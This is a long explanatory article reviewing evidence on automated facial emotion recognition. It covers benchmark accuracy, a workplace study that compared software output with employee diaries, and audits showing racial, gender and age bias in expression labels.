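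FaceReader's 14.9% may be unreliable. It is below the roughly one in six expected from blind guessing, which is odd for a program that does so well on clear photographs. The team joined all the clips into one long file for FaceReader and then matched its output to each clip by time, so a small drift in timing could have assigned predictions to the wrong clip. DAN's fall from about 90% to 49% is probably a better guide to how much harder the videos are.

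### General models

Vision-language models have mostly done worse than specialised networks on the standard sets, but the comparison is less fair than it looks. The table combines the review's results with those from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 20 general models, which covers 11,072 images.

| System | RAF-DB | FER+ | AffectNet (8 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHAN, trained on each dataset | 92.6% | 90.9% | 65.1% |
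| S2D, trained only on AffectNet | 76.2% | 64.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.0% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8% | 58.0% | 50.5% |
| InternVL3-38B | 78.7% | 66.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 35.1% | 13.3% |

MHAN had trained on other images from each dataset, with labels from the same source as the test labels. S2D had no such training for RAF-DB and FER+, and on those two datasets it did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and InternVL3-38B. Much of the specialised networks' lead may therefore come from training on labels from the same source as the test. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small general model on several datasets of labelled faces. It reached 68.8% overall, compared with 61.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the 20.

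GPT-5 scored so low because, like GPT-4o, it tended to label blurry faces "neutral". Results can be quite different on sharp images. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which GPT-4o outperformed FaceReader 7 on the posed WSEFEP photographs.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. The most recent test is *Chehre*, for which 203 people acted out emojis on video and a program transferred their movements to synthetic faces. *Chehre* tested models in July and August 2026 by giving them each video with up to six possible labels. GPT-5.6-Terra, with reasoning switched off, picked the human raters' top-scoring label for 42.7% of videos, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 43.5%. But the raters often disagreed with each other about the best label, with an agreement score of only 0.305 out of a possible 1.

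Hallmen and colleagues have the strongest evidence for general models. They tested 11 small, freely downloadable models on their generated portraits. For the five emotions with the most expert agreement, the models' written answers agreed with an individual expert at 0.425 on average, a little worse than a second expert did (0.468). When the researchers instead asked about one emotion at a time and used the probability of "yes", the average rose to 0.553, and all 11 models scored higher than the second expert. About half the gain came from asking about each emotion separately and the rest from using the probability.

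So a model that seems poor at labelling faces may only be poor at writing down its answer. But the gain was small and inconsistent on photographs of real people posing. The average of three experts agreed with a fourth at 0.563, and only one model beat that. On the other 35 emotions, the experts' agreement was only 0.163, so their ratings provided hardly any standard for judging the models. Their agreement was slightly below chance for "interest", which a sales or meeting tool might well report.

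### Which emotions does software mix up?

*FIELDS* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs a 3D face from a photograph, and lists the errors the system still makes on AffectNet. It confuses fear and surprise because both can widen the eyes, and anger and disgust because both can tense the lower face. It also mistakes sadness for a neutral expression when the corners of the mouth barely move. These mistakes happen because the expressions themselves are similar. In Ekman's scheme, surprise and one version of fear share three action units and differ mainly in the dropped jaw.

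Happiness has no close neighbour of this kind because it is the only one of the six predicted faces that pulls the lip corners up. In *Faces or Models?* (2026), all five specialised models recognised at least 99% of happy faces. In *High-fidelity avatars for behavior and cognition research in virtual environments*, people also recognised more than 99% of happy faces in each of three tests, while their accuracy for fear ranged from 68% to 92%.

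Systems also recognise happiness better partly because it is more common in training data. Zhang and colleagues gathered 359,189 labelled faces from public sources; 41% were happy, 4% fearful and 3% contemptuous. In their benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82% for happiness, 49% for anger, 43% for fear and 9% for contempt.

The systems still recognise happiness better than negative emotions when conditions get harder. On the CREMA-D videos, the average F1 score of the 11 systems was 65% for happiness, 22% for sadness, 17% for anger and 14% for fear. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues found that every system was biased towards happiness, the vision-language models most strongly. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* found a similar gap for body language. The best Gemini model, Pro 2, did better than people on positive gestures (85% against 76%) but much worse on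 negative ones (59% against 77%).

A workplace tool is therefore most likely to be right about the expression when it reports a smile, and most likely to miss expressions such as frustration or worry. A chart of a team's mood could look positive partly for that reason.

### What an ordinary call does to the picture

Finding the face is easy in good recordings. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues report that a modern face detector missed a face in only 100 of the 564,785 frames in CREMA-D, and most of those 100 were black. The problems start with the input to the expression network.

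The 2026 review lists turned heads, hair, glasses, masks, hands, uneven light, motion blur and low resolution as causes of error, but doesn't quantify the effect of each. A laptop camera on a desk films the face from below, which changes the apparent distance between brows and eyes. A window behind the speaker leaves the face dark, and a lamp to one side casts shadows that can hide a crease or look like one. A network trained mostly on well-lit frontal faces may treat these changes as part of the expression.

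Obstructions remove information by covering parts of the face. A hand resting on the chin can hide the lowered lip corners of a sad expression, and thick glasses frames can hide the brows.

Low resolution can make a result useless, as GPT-5's "neutral" answers show. Given the same images, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about three times as often on RAF-DB, so the effect depends heavily on the model. A system that works on a full-screen face may not work on a small tile in a crowded call.

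Video compression seems to have little effect on accuracy until it becomes heavy. *Robust Emotion Recognition from Low Quality and Low Bit Rate Video* (2017) tested a recognition model on videos that had been shrunk and compressed to different degrees. Performance barely fell while the picture still looked good to excellent, but suffered as the distortion grew. *Optimized Learned Image Compression for Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) also attributes a significant decline in accuracy to high compression, which removes facial detail. Call software generally compresses video more when bandwidth is short, so a participant with a weak connection may get less accurate readings than colleagues in the same meeting.

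Talking makes facial expressions harder for these systems to classify, and a better camera will not fix that. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) reports that five image-based models performed near chance on spontaneous videos of children, even after the researchers combined the results from many frames. Most frames were neutral or caught the face between expressions, and the largest movements came from speech. Children in a laboratory differ from adults in a meeting and fidget more, but the adults also talk, and a system that analyses one frame at a time cannot easily tell a mouth open in mid-word from a dropped jaw.

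### Do voice, words and situation help?

Adding sound improves accuracy, though perhaps not by much. The review describes MMA-DFER, a system that combines face video with audio. It scored 77.9% on one split of DFEW, a set of 16,372 video clips with seven emotion labels, while its visual component alone scored 67.2%. Some of that gap of almost 11 points comes from better training rather than sound, because the researchers had frozen the visual component and added only a simple classifier to it when they tested it alone.

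Adding audio appears to help less when the comparison is with S2D, the best video-only system. Across the whole of DFEW, MMA-DFER, which uses both audio and video, scored 77.5% and S2D scored 76.0%. On MAFW, which has 11 labels, they scored 58.5% and 57.4%. The systems differ in other ways too, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of audio. They do suggest that audio adds less when the face model is strong, at least when the goal is to match the raters' labels.

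In the review's results for text, the DFER-CLIP system's accuracy on DFEW rose from 70.3% to 71.3% when the researchers replaced emotion names with written descriptions of each expression. The text described the labels, not what anyone in the clip said, so the result doesn't show how much a meeting transcript would help.

Of all the cues to a person's emotion, the situation might matter most. When people rated the actors' photographs in Le Mau and colleagues' study, the written scenario usually influenced them more than the face. Software could in principle use similar information, such as the fact that an account manager's client has just cancelled a contract. Researchers have had little data to test this on, because few large datasets pair faces with synchronised speech, body movement and a record of what was going on. A system with that information might also label the account manager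 as upset regardless of the face in the video.

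## Does the software agree with how office workers say they feel?

In *I Didn’t Know I Looked Angry*, Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022) recorded the faces of employees at a large technology company while they did their normal jobs, and also asked them how they felt. Three of the five authors worked at Microsoft, and one of them, Daniel McDuff, had helped develop the software they tested.

### One working day at 15 desks

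The participants were nine women and six men, most of them in research jobs. Each took part on a day with no more than two meetings, so the results mostly concern people working alone at a screen. A webcam on top of the monitor pointed down at the face at about 30 degrees. The software analysed the picture on the employee's own computer and kept only the scores. It also logged typing and mouse activity, switches between windows, and the distance from face to screen. It ran for 104 hours, about seven hours per person.

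The emotion detector followed the design of Barsoum and colleagues and used the same eight labels as FER+. It gave each of seven emotions a score from 0 to 1, and the score for "neutral" was 1 minus the sum of those seven.

Meanwhile, the employees kept diaries, describing their feelings in their own words every 30 minutes and whenever they changed tasks. One wrote at 3:45pm that she was "feeling eh, this is slow and tiring". The 15 diaries held 331 entries.

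A phrase like that can't be compared directly with a set of scores, so the researchers reduced both to valence:

1. Two researchers coded every diary entry as positive, negative or neutral. Where the feeling was unclear, they also considered the task. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
2. They averaged the software's scores over five-minute blocks. Anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as negative, and happiness and surprise as positive.
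3. They compared each diary entry with the block just before it. An entry at 9:30, for example, went with the scores from 9:25 to 9:30.

Both signals were available for 215 entries. Some data were missing because employees had taken a laptop to a meeting or a coffee shop, and the software ran only on their desktop computers.

### From "neutral" to 58.6%

For 11 of the 15 employees, "neutral" had the highest score in every block of the day, but the employees' diary entries as a whole were spread fairly evenly across positive, neutral and negative. *Event-Level Emotion Recognition in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis* (2026) found that "neutral" also dominated in field recordings of climbers, and suggests that software may give this label to people who are concentrating.

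Kaur and colleagues therefore set "neutral" aside and tried other ways of reading the scores. The simplest was to take the strongest remaining emotion. Another was to look for spikes, when an emotion scored at least 0.20 and was above that person's average for the day. They excluded from these spikes any "baseline emotion", which scored above zero for at least 90% of the day.

The same scores can make a block neutral, negative or positive, depending on the rule used to label it. Suppose an employee's scores in one block are 0.46 for neutral, 0.32 for sadness and 0.22 for happiness. If the highest score decides the label, the block is neutral. If "neutral" is excluded, sadness is strongest and the block is negative. The spike rule also drops sadness as a baseline emotion, because it is present nearly all day. That leaves happiness, which is above its usual average of 0.05, so the block is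 positive.

Finally, the researchers added computer activity. They called an employee "active" when typing or mouse use was above that person's daily average and the face was closer to the screen than usual. If the software rated an active employee's emotion as negative or neutral, they changed the rating to positive. The match counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Scoring rule | Matches with the diary (of 215) | Share |
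|---|---|---|
| Strongest emotion other than neutral | 76 | 35.4% |
| Strongest emotion, adjusted for computer activity | 65 | 30.2% |
| Spikes, without baseline emotions | 78 | 36.3% |
| Spikes, adjusted for computer activity | 126 | 58.6% |

Random guessing among three answers would match about 72 entries. Picking the strongest emotion matched 76, which could easily be luck, and the spike rule matched two more. Only the last rule clearly beat chance.

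Kaur and colleagues give the detector's benchmark accuracy as about 87%. The benchmark had eight possible answers, compared with three in the office study, so correct guesses were much less likely. But it tested whether the software matched expression labels rather than felt emotion, and the cameras and setting also differed. We can't tell from the study how much each difference contributed, because the software stored no video, so nobody could check its labels against the employees' faces.

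### Yawns, glances and a high screen

The next day, the researchers showed each employee charts of the software's output overlaid with their diary entries, and asked about the mismatches. One employee explained that the "surprise" in their chart was yawning, which also opens the mouth wide and raises the brows. Because surprise counted as positive, a tired employee's yawn could be counted as a positive emotion in the comparison.

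The software detected a lot of "anger" in another employee. This person was short, sat far back and looked up at the screen, and thought their raised eyes looked angry. The employee added that "even my friends tell me I look angry when I'm working". So the software may have agreed with human observers but still been wrong about what the employee felt.

A third employee tended to glance sideways when someone walked past the office, and suspected that the software read this straight-faced look as contempt. The researchers did not test these explanations, which are the employees' own guesses. If the guesses are right, some of the errors are regular enough to correct. The employee who yawned wanted to correct theirs by changing the label, but the new label would be wrong whenever they were actually surprised.

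Sadness was a baseline emotion for all nine women but not for most of the men. The diaries recorded a mix of good, bad and neutral moments, which gives little reason to think that all nine women were sad for most of the day. The software may be detecting traces of sadness in some women's faces when they are resting or concentrating. The women also had more happiness spikes than the men, which Kaur and colleagues regard as support for earlier research in which women expressed more positive emotion. One day of scores from nine women is too little data to confirm either interpretation.

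Despite these errors, the employees judged 183 of the 215 points (85%) to be accurate. The charts also showed their typing, mouse use and posture, so they were judging more than the emotion labels. One employee was impressed that the activity data alone revealed the previous day's to-do list. Most had also expected little from the software, and Kaur and colleagues warn that this may have made them generous. An employer who asks staff whether a dashboard looks right could therefore get a reassuring answer even if its emotion labels are barely more accurate than guessing.

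### How much does 58.6% prove?

The researchers based the activity rule on interviews with the same employees they tested it on. In those interviews, they learned that the software often gave negative labels to employees who were absorbed in a task, although the employees saw this as a good state. They applied the resulting rule to the same 215 points, and they also chose the 0.20 threshold for spikes by trying different values on this data. A fair test would fix the rule and the threshold in advance and use new employees, and the match would probably be lower.

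The rule raised the match for spikes by 48 points out of 215 but lowered the match for the strongest emotion by 11. Kaur and colleagues do not report how well typing and posture alone would match the diaries, so it is unclear how much of the 58.6% comes from the face.

Of the 89 remaining mismatches, 15 confused positive with negative. In the other 74, either the worker's report or the software's label was "neutral". The activity rule increased the number of neutral moments that the software labeled positive from 11 to 28. This error matters more to a manager who wants to know whether a team is pleased or just busy than to someone keeping a private mood journal.

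If a third of the points would match by chance, 58.6% agreement corresponds to about 0.38 on the chance-adjusted scale on which the two diary coders reached 0.77. The sample is also effectively smaller than 215, because the points come from 15 people, about 14 each, and one person who yawns a lot can produce several errors of the same kind.

Kaur and colleagues also report that, under the last rule, a chi-squared test found no significant difference between the software and the diaries (p = 0.39). This does not show that the two agree, because the test appears to compare only the total number of positive, neutral and negative moments in each source. If an employee has a good morning and a bad afternoon, and the software reports the reverse, the totals are identical even though the software is wrong all day. A small sample can also hide a real difference. The 58.6% is the better measure of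 agreement because it counts matches moment by moment.

### Is the diary the right answer?

The diaries also had errors. The software recorded several spikes of surprise for one employee who, when asked about them, remembered finding a very useful research paper that day but forgetting to record it. Another had forgotten to note how happy she felt after a good meeting. In both cases, the software may have detected an emotion that was missing from the diary. The timing was also imperfect, since an entry could describe a whole half-hour while the comparison used only the last five minutes of it.

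For these reasons, Kaur and colleagues treat self-report as one signal of emotion rather than as ground truth, and the software's output as another. They argue that neither should replace the other. That is reasonable, but the software still looks inaccurate. For its strongest emotion to have been right every time, the diaries would have to be wrong at 139 of the 215 points, which is hard to believe, especially as the researchers checked the diaries against a standard mood questionnaire that the employees filled in at the start and end of the day.

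A better reference for judging the software would show how consistent people's own answers are. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) describes a study of 17 knowledge workers between July 2025 and March 2026. The workers recorded how they felt during the day and later rated the same dimensions again while watching video clips of particular moments. If someone's two answers about a moment differ, we can't expect software to match both. The system built from this data estimates well-being from computer activity, so the study does not test face analysis.

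Self-reports and observers' labels also differ for speech and text. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested whether speech and text models trained on observers' labels could predict what speakers said they felt. For material that seemed personally significant to the speaker, agreement on valence reached about 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1. If the same holds for faces, routine work at a screen would be one of the harder settings, because little of it matters that much to the worker.

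### What have later studies found?

The later studies with the most similar methods took place outside the office or used different kinds of tasks. *MoodCam* (Islam, Zhang and Bae, 2024) followed 25 people for four weeks. An app recorded their facial movements when they unlocked their phones or opened certain apps, and asked about their mood three times a day. The researchers trained their models on these self-reports, which avoids the problem of learning from strangers' labels.

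Even so, the models did only modestly better than chance. For valence, or how good or bad a person's mood was, at a given moment, the AUC was 0.64. This means the model would rank a randomly chosen good moment above a randomly chosen bad one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might help to reveal a trend over weeks, but it is a poor basis for approaching an employee about their mood on a particular day.

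Face software again misread concentration in an experiment by Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*. Twenty people each held two conversations with a humanoid robot and then reported what they had felt. The software labelled 25 of the 40 conversations as disgust or anger, while the participants most often reported happiness (14), calmness (9) or attention (8). Of the eight conversations in which people reported attention, the software labelled five as disgust.

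The software had no label for calmness or attention, so the researchers also calculated its accuracy for only the emotions it could detect. It was right in 5 of 21 conversations (23.8%), compared with 16.7% for guessing. An analysis of the participants' words by OpenAI's GPT-4 matched how they said they felt in 45% of all 40 conversations, but recognised only one of the eight attentive ones. Dragut and colleagues blame the software's errors on a "poker face" that people adopt when talking to a machine. But the study did not have human raters label the faces, so the software may instead have misread ordinary expressions.

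A general vision-language model can consider the task a person is doing as well as their face. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on people doing practical tasks with a robot. They compared its descriptions with what observers wrote, not with people's own reports, and the descriptions scored 0.860 for similarity in meaning. That score looks high partly because of the scale, on which an older system scored 0.771 even though its whole answer could be "neutral person, scissors, chair".

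Hong and colleagues also compared how positive the wording was, on a scale from -1 to 1. On average, the older system's output was 0.43 more negative than the observers' descriptions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.58 more positive. The researchers count this in Gemini's favour because the observers' descriptions were neutral to positive, but Gemini's output was further from those descriptions than the older system's was. An employer who switched to a model like Gemini might get fewer false reports of anger and more false reports of contentment.

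*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports that many participants had no detectable facial reaction even when they felt strong discomfort, and that some smiled. Skin conductance was a more reliable sign of discomfort. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* found that facial scores correlated strongly with self-reported joy during joyful videos but did not correlate significantly with self-reported sadness during sad ones. If the software misses quiet unhappiness, it would fail at one of the main tasks an employer might buy it for.

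There is even less evidence from meetings. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* used both facial analysis and self-reports to study pairs of people on video calls. It used the software to measure changes in how a face looks to the other person on the call, and does not claim that the software reveals feelings.

### Does a personal baseline fix the problem?

If someone's face always looks a little sad or angry to the software, subtracting that person's usual scores should help. In the Microsoft study, the spike rule did this but helped very little until the researchers added data on computer activity. Results were more encouraging in a laboratory study, *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova, 2026), in which researchers showed 88 people pictures of dogs and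 invited them to donate money. FaceReader's scores agreed better with people's own ratings when the researchers subtracted a baseline recorded just before each picture.

In that experiment, though, the researchers knew when each picture appeared, so they could attribute any change from the baseline to the picture. An office camera has no known event to measure from. If its baseline comes from a stressful week, the scores won't show ordinary unhappiness, because it is already part of the baseline.

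Long recordings show that people's scores differ in stable ways. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) analysed 30 months of facial scores from 49 employees of a Chinese technology organisation. Among the 22 with enough data, stable differences between people accounted for 19.3% of the variation in daily valence. People who scored low in the first half of their records also tended to score low in the second half (correlation 0.64).

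Sun interprets this as stability in people's emotional dispositions. It could equally reflect the shape of a face or the angle between a desk and the ceiling camera, and the dataset has no self-reports to separate these explanations. The software agreed with trained human raters on 88.2% of 1,000 sampled frames, but that checks only the expression labels. A software version change accounted for another 7.6% of the variation, so an employer would need to set new baselines after an update or risk mistaking its effect for a change in morale.

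Baselines look most useful for averages over many people. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured smiles in 405,448 phone videos from 233 Americans over a week and subtracted each person's average. Smiles were weakest on Monday and strongest on Sunday. The daily averages correlated at 0.92 with happiness in a national poll, but there were only seven of them, and the poll surveyed different people. The result shows that smiles and happiness rise and fall together across a population, but not whether a given participant smiled more on their own happier days.

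Averaging scores across people reduces random errors by the square root of the number of people, so they become about 15 times smaller with 233 people but only three times smaller with a team of nine. It does not reduce errors that everyone shares. In the study by Poh and colleagues, smiling dipped at about 9am and 3pm on weekdays. The daily rhythm broadly matched earlier research in which people reported their own moods, so some of the dip may be a real drop in happiness. Some of it may also be concentration, and if a whole team is concentrating, its average will look as unhappy as one person's score.

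## Does it misread some faces more than others?

An error-rate gap is the difference in how often a system is wrong for two groups of people. If software wrongly labels 4% of men's calm faces "angry" and 1% of women's, the gap is three percentage points. Kaur and colleagues' software found day-long "sadness" in all nine women at their desks. This may be an example of such a gap, unless the women really did look sadder than the men.

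Average scores can't show whether software misreads some faces more than others. Suppose a company runs its software on staff photographs, and the sales team gets a higher average happiness score than the engineers. If the photographer asked the sales team to smile for a brochure but took the engineers' pictures for security passes, software that made no mistakes would still give the two teams different averages.

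A fair comparison needs faces with the same expression. Researchers can limit the comparison to people who smile equally broadly or whose coded muscle movements match. They can also give everyone the same instruction in the same studio, or use an image generator to try to change only a face's apparent age or gender. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (Xu, White and colleagues, 2020) reports that Emily Denton and colleagues tried the last method on a smile detector. When the generator changed the faces' apparent age, the detector's label switched from "smiling" to "not smiling" for 7% of them. The main weakness of this method is that the generator may have altered some of the mouths too.

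Generating a new face for each emotion would not work as well. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) collected 56,000 portraits from eight image generators, using prompts that named one of six emotions or none. Prompts for negative emotions such as sadness and fear produced more white, middle-aged and male faces than the prompt without an emotion. In a test set made this way, the sad faces would differ from the neutral ones in race, age and gender, and a system could score well partly by recognising those differences.

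### Basketball players with the same smile

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) matched people on their smiles, using 400 official portraits of NBA players from the 2016–17 season and two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Rhue explains in *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, an article in The Conversation, that the players were chosen because they are similar in age, gender, clothing and athleticism, and all look at the camera.

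On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft rated them three times as contemptuous. Rhue then compared players with similar smiles. Face++ still gave Black players higher anger scores, however much they smiled. Microsoft gave them higher contempt scores only when their expressions were ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as the smiles widened.

Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, both smile in their portraits. Face++ gave them almost identical smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. Yet it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry. Microsoft's happiness scores were much closer, at 93% for Collison and 98% for Hayward.

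Matching on smiles is much better than comparing raw averages, but the matched faces can still differ. One player may have lowered his brows while smiling, and the software's smile scores may contain errors. The study also had no independent expression labels, so it measured a difference in scores between players with similar smiles, not an error rate. Both services may have changed in the years since, and Microsoft has withdrawn its emotion scores.

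If a product behaved as Microsoft's did, a Black employee would have to smile more broadly than a white colleague to avoid a negative score. Rhue told the University of Maryland's Smith Brain Trust (2022) that Black workers already often face this demand from people. A sales associate, for example, may need "huge smiles" to seem pleasant to others.

### Small groups and older faces

Xu and colleagues measured errors directly by training a standard network on 11,512 images from RAF-DB, the set of web photographs described earlier, and testing it on another 2,876. For each group, they calculated the accuracy for each of the seven expression labels and averaged the results, so that the many happy faces would not dominate. The last column of the table shows the results for a second network, which they trained to disregard race, gender and age.

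| Group | Test images | Standard network | Network trained to disregard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,257 | 72.3% | 74.2% |
| Women | 1,619 | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| Caucasian | 2,225 | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| African American | 204 | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| Asian | 447 | 67.8% | 70.4% |
| Aged 0–3 | 158 | 80.2% | 65.0% |
| Aged 4–19 | 471 | 61.1% | 69.9% |
| Aged 20–39 | 1,654 | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Aged 40–69 | 501 | 73.8% | 72.1% |
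| Aged 70 and over | 92 | 60.8% | 62.2% |

The standard network's accuracy differed by less than two points between men and women, but it was about seven points lower for Asian faces than for Caucasian faces. The network was most accurate on African American faces, although they were the smallest racial group in the data, so a smaller share of the data does not always lead to lower accuracy.

Some of these figures depend on very few faces. Only three of the people aged 70 and over had the label "fear", and three had "anger". One more correct answer among the three fearful faces would raise accuracy for fear by 33 points and the group's average by almost five. Three photographs could therefore account for the 14-point gap between this group and people aged 20 to 39. Xu and colleagues warn that results for the smallest groups are likely to be unstable.

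*Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, by Kim, Bryant and colleagues, provides better evidence on age. The researchers used studio photographs of 171 adults, each posing five emotions and a neutral face, so every age group showed the same mix of expressions. They tested Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and a product from Sighthound in 2019 and again in 2020. All four were most accurate for people aged 19 to 31 and least accurate for people aged 69 to 80. None averaged more than 68% for the oldest group, although human judges had identified at least 95% of the expressions in the final set of photographs. The researchers found that gender did not explain the age gap.

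For a simple task, the gaps can be small. Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of network to detect only whether a person was smiling, using CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs. Its accuracy was 93.6% for women and 91.2% for men, and 93.5% for younger people and 91.0% for older people. But an employer who looked only at these figures could easily miss that the error rate was about 1.7 times as high for older men (10.4%) as for younger women (6.2%).

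### What have audits found since?

*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) tested two networks, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet, on FairFace, a large set of photographs that annotators had sorted by apparent race. Khan and Stinson took up to 50 faces for each combination of network, race and predicted emotion, 2,650 in all, and recorded which faces were actually smiling or neutral. The table covers only the faces that the networks labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. Its last column covers the faces that were neither smiling nor neutral.

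| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral | Some other expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |

More than half of the negative labels on white faces went to people who were smiling or neutral. For Indian faces, the share was 89%. The neutral share for every other group, including Middle Eastern faces at 51.4%, showed a statistically significant difference from the share for white faces. The differences in the smiling share were not statistically significant for Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

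Khan and Stinson interpret this as bias, but the percentages also depend on how many people in each group were frowning. Suppose software gives a negative label to 5% of smiling or neutral faces and to 60% of frowning ones, whatever the person's race. In a group with 100 frowns among 1,000 photographs, it produces 60 correct negative labels and 45 wrong ones, so 43% are wrong. In a group with 40 frowns among 1,000, it produces 24 correct labels and 48 wrong ones, so 67% are wrong, even though the software's error rates are the same for both groups. To rule out this explanation, a study would need to measure how often each group's smiling faces get a negative label, which can't be done with a sample chosen by predicted emotion.

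The audit is good evidence that popular training sets can produce software that labels many smiling people as angry or sad. Although the audit is recent, the two networks date from 2021 and 2022, so it is weaker evidence about the products now on sale.

Users can also ask vision-language models about a person's character, which raises a further problem. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) tested five small, downloadable models on 5,010 faces, asking about 100 personality traits such as "brave", "reliable" and "snobbish". They left out words like "happy" and "angry", which a viewer might reasonably judge from a picture. No photograph shows whether a stranger is reliable, so the answers should not vary with race or gender.

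Every model gave above-average probabilities of "yes" for men on more than 60% of the negative traits and for Middle Eastern people on at least 88% of them. The models also tended to link negative traits with darker skin and positive ones with lighter skin.

Malik and colleagues summarise this in a score from 0 to 100, which counts the traits on which a model's answers differ significantly between groups, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. The five models scored between 98 and 100, but these scores are less precise than they sound. The researchers asked about each trait in five wordings and counted the trait if any wording produced a significant difference. Five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would give at least one false positive 23% of the time, so even an unbiased model would probably score above 0. The score also doesn't reflect the size of the differences, and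 with thousands of images even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

The team balanced the images by group but not by expression, so some of the gap between men and women may come from who was smiling. Even so, the answers would be no more useful to an employer, because rating someone as reliable based on a smile is still a guess about character from one picture.

### Uneven data

Some groups appear much less often than others in the training sets. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) examined several popular expression datasets, including RAF-DB and AffectNet, and found that white people make up over half of the images, while people over 54 make up less than 5%. In *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021), Park, Bernstein and colleagues looked at 92 face datasets and found only five with at least one person older than 65. Only about a quarter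 of the 92 are described as recording ages, so a few of the others may also include older people.

Training usually reduces the total error over all images, which favours large groups. In Xu and colleagues' data, 77.4% of the faces were Caucasian and 7.1% were African American. Raising accuracy on Caucasian faces by one percentage point would improve the total as much as raising it by 11 points on African American faces.

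The mix of expressions within each group also matters. In the same test images, raters had labelled 9.5% of the men angry but only 2.8% of the women, and Xu and colleagues kept a similar mix in the training images. A network trained on such data can improve its score by treating a beard or a heavy jaw as a weak sign of anger, even without gender labels.

General models learn from much larger collections, which seem to contain a similar pattern. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million image addresses from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images that developers use to train image generators. They found 79,902 usable faces and used software to estimate each person's age, gender, race and expression.

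A score from −1 to 1 measured how strongly each group was associated with each emotion, with 0 meaning no association. The score for men and anger was 0.42, which means the data lie 42% of the way from no association to a collection in which every angry face is male. If men are 60% of all the faces, roughly what one of the two gender classifiers estimated, they are about 77% of the angry ones (60% plus 42% of the remaining 40%). Women and happiness had a weaker association of 0.19. The links between race and emotion were slight and partly depended on which software estimated race.

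The expression software in this analysis was trained on datasets including AffectNet, and it correctly classifies about 66% of AffectNet's test images. So some of the link between men and anger may come from the software rather than the photographs. The analysis also can't show what a given vision-language model has learned, because developers may use other or filtered data.

### When the label depends on who is smiling

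If raters expect women to be happy and men to be angry, their labels will carry that expectation into the software. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, looked for this by comparing men and women who had made the same movements. Their test for unbiased labels is a simple equation:

P("happy" given action units 6 and 12, man) = P("happy" given action units 6 and 12, woman)

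These are the raised cheeks and lip corners of the predicted happy face, which Chen and Joo detected with an earlier version of OpenFace. They first checked OpenFace against 24,600 expert-coded photographs and found no significant gender gap. For raised cheeks, it was right on 85.9% of men and 86.0% of women. The next table shows how often people with both movements were labeled "happy".

| Dataset | Source | Men labelled happy | Women labelled happy |
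|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| Chicago Face Database | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, labelled by hand | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% |

In all three web datasets, women were more likely than men to be labeled "happy" for the same smile. The bias was reversed for anger, with men more likely to get the label. Younger people were more likely than older people to be labeled "happy". Chen and Joo found no systematic difference by race, but most people in the datasets were white, so this is weak evidence that there is none.

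The researchers conclude that the laboratory sets are free of the gender bias, perhaps because experts vet those images, but this may overstate how fair those sets are. In the Chicago database, one of the laboratory sets, 38% of the men and 49% of the women who pulled up their lip corners without raising their cheeks were labeled "happy". This gap is about as large as in the web datasets, but the sample was too small for it to be statistically significant.

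A network can learn this bias. AffectNet used a network trained on its hand-labelled images to label about 540,000 more. Among faces with neither smile movement, the network labelled 15% of the men and 24% of the women as happy.

The comparison can't show why raters treated men and women differently. They may have applied a stereotype or responded to the shape of the face, since men's brows tend to be lower. *Facial Impressions Are Predicted by the Structure of Group Stereotypes* found that a person's own stereotypes about race and gender groups predict the traits they see in faces from those groups. This is some separate evidence for stereotypes, because the shape of a face can't explain why two people judge it differently.

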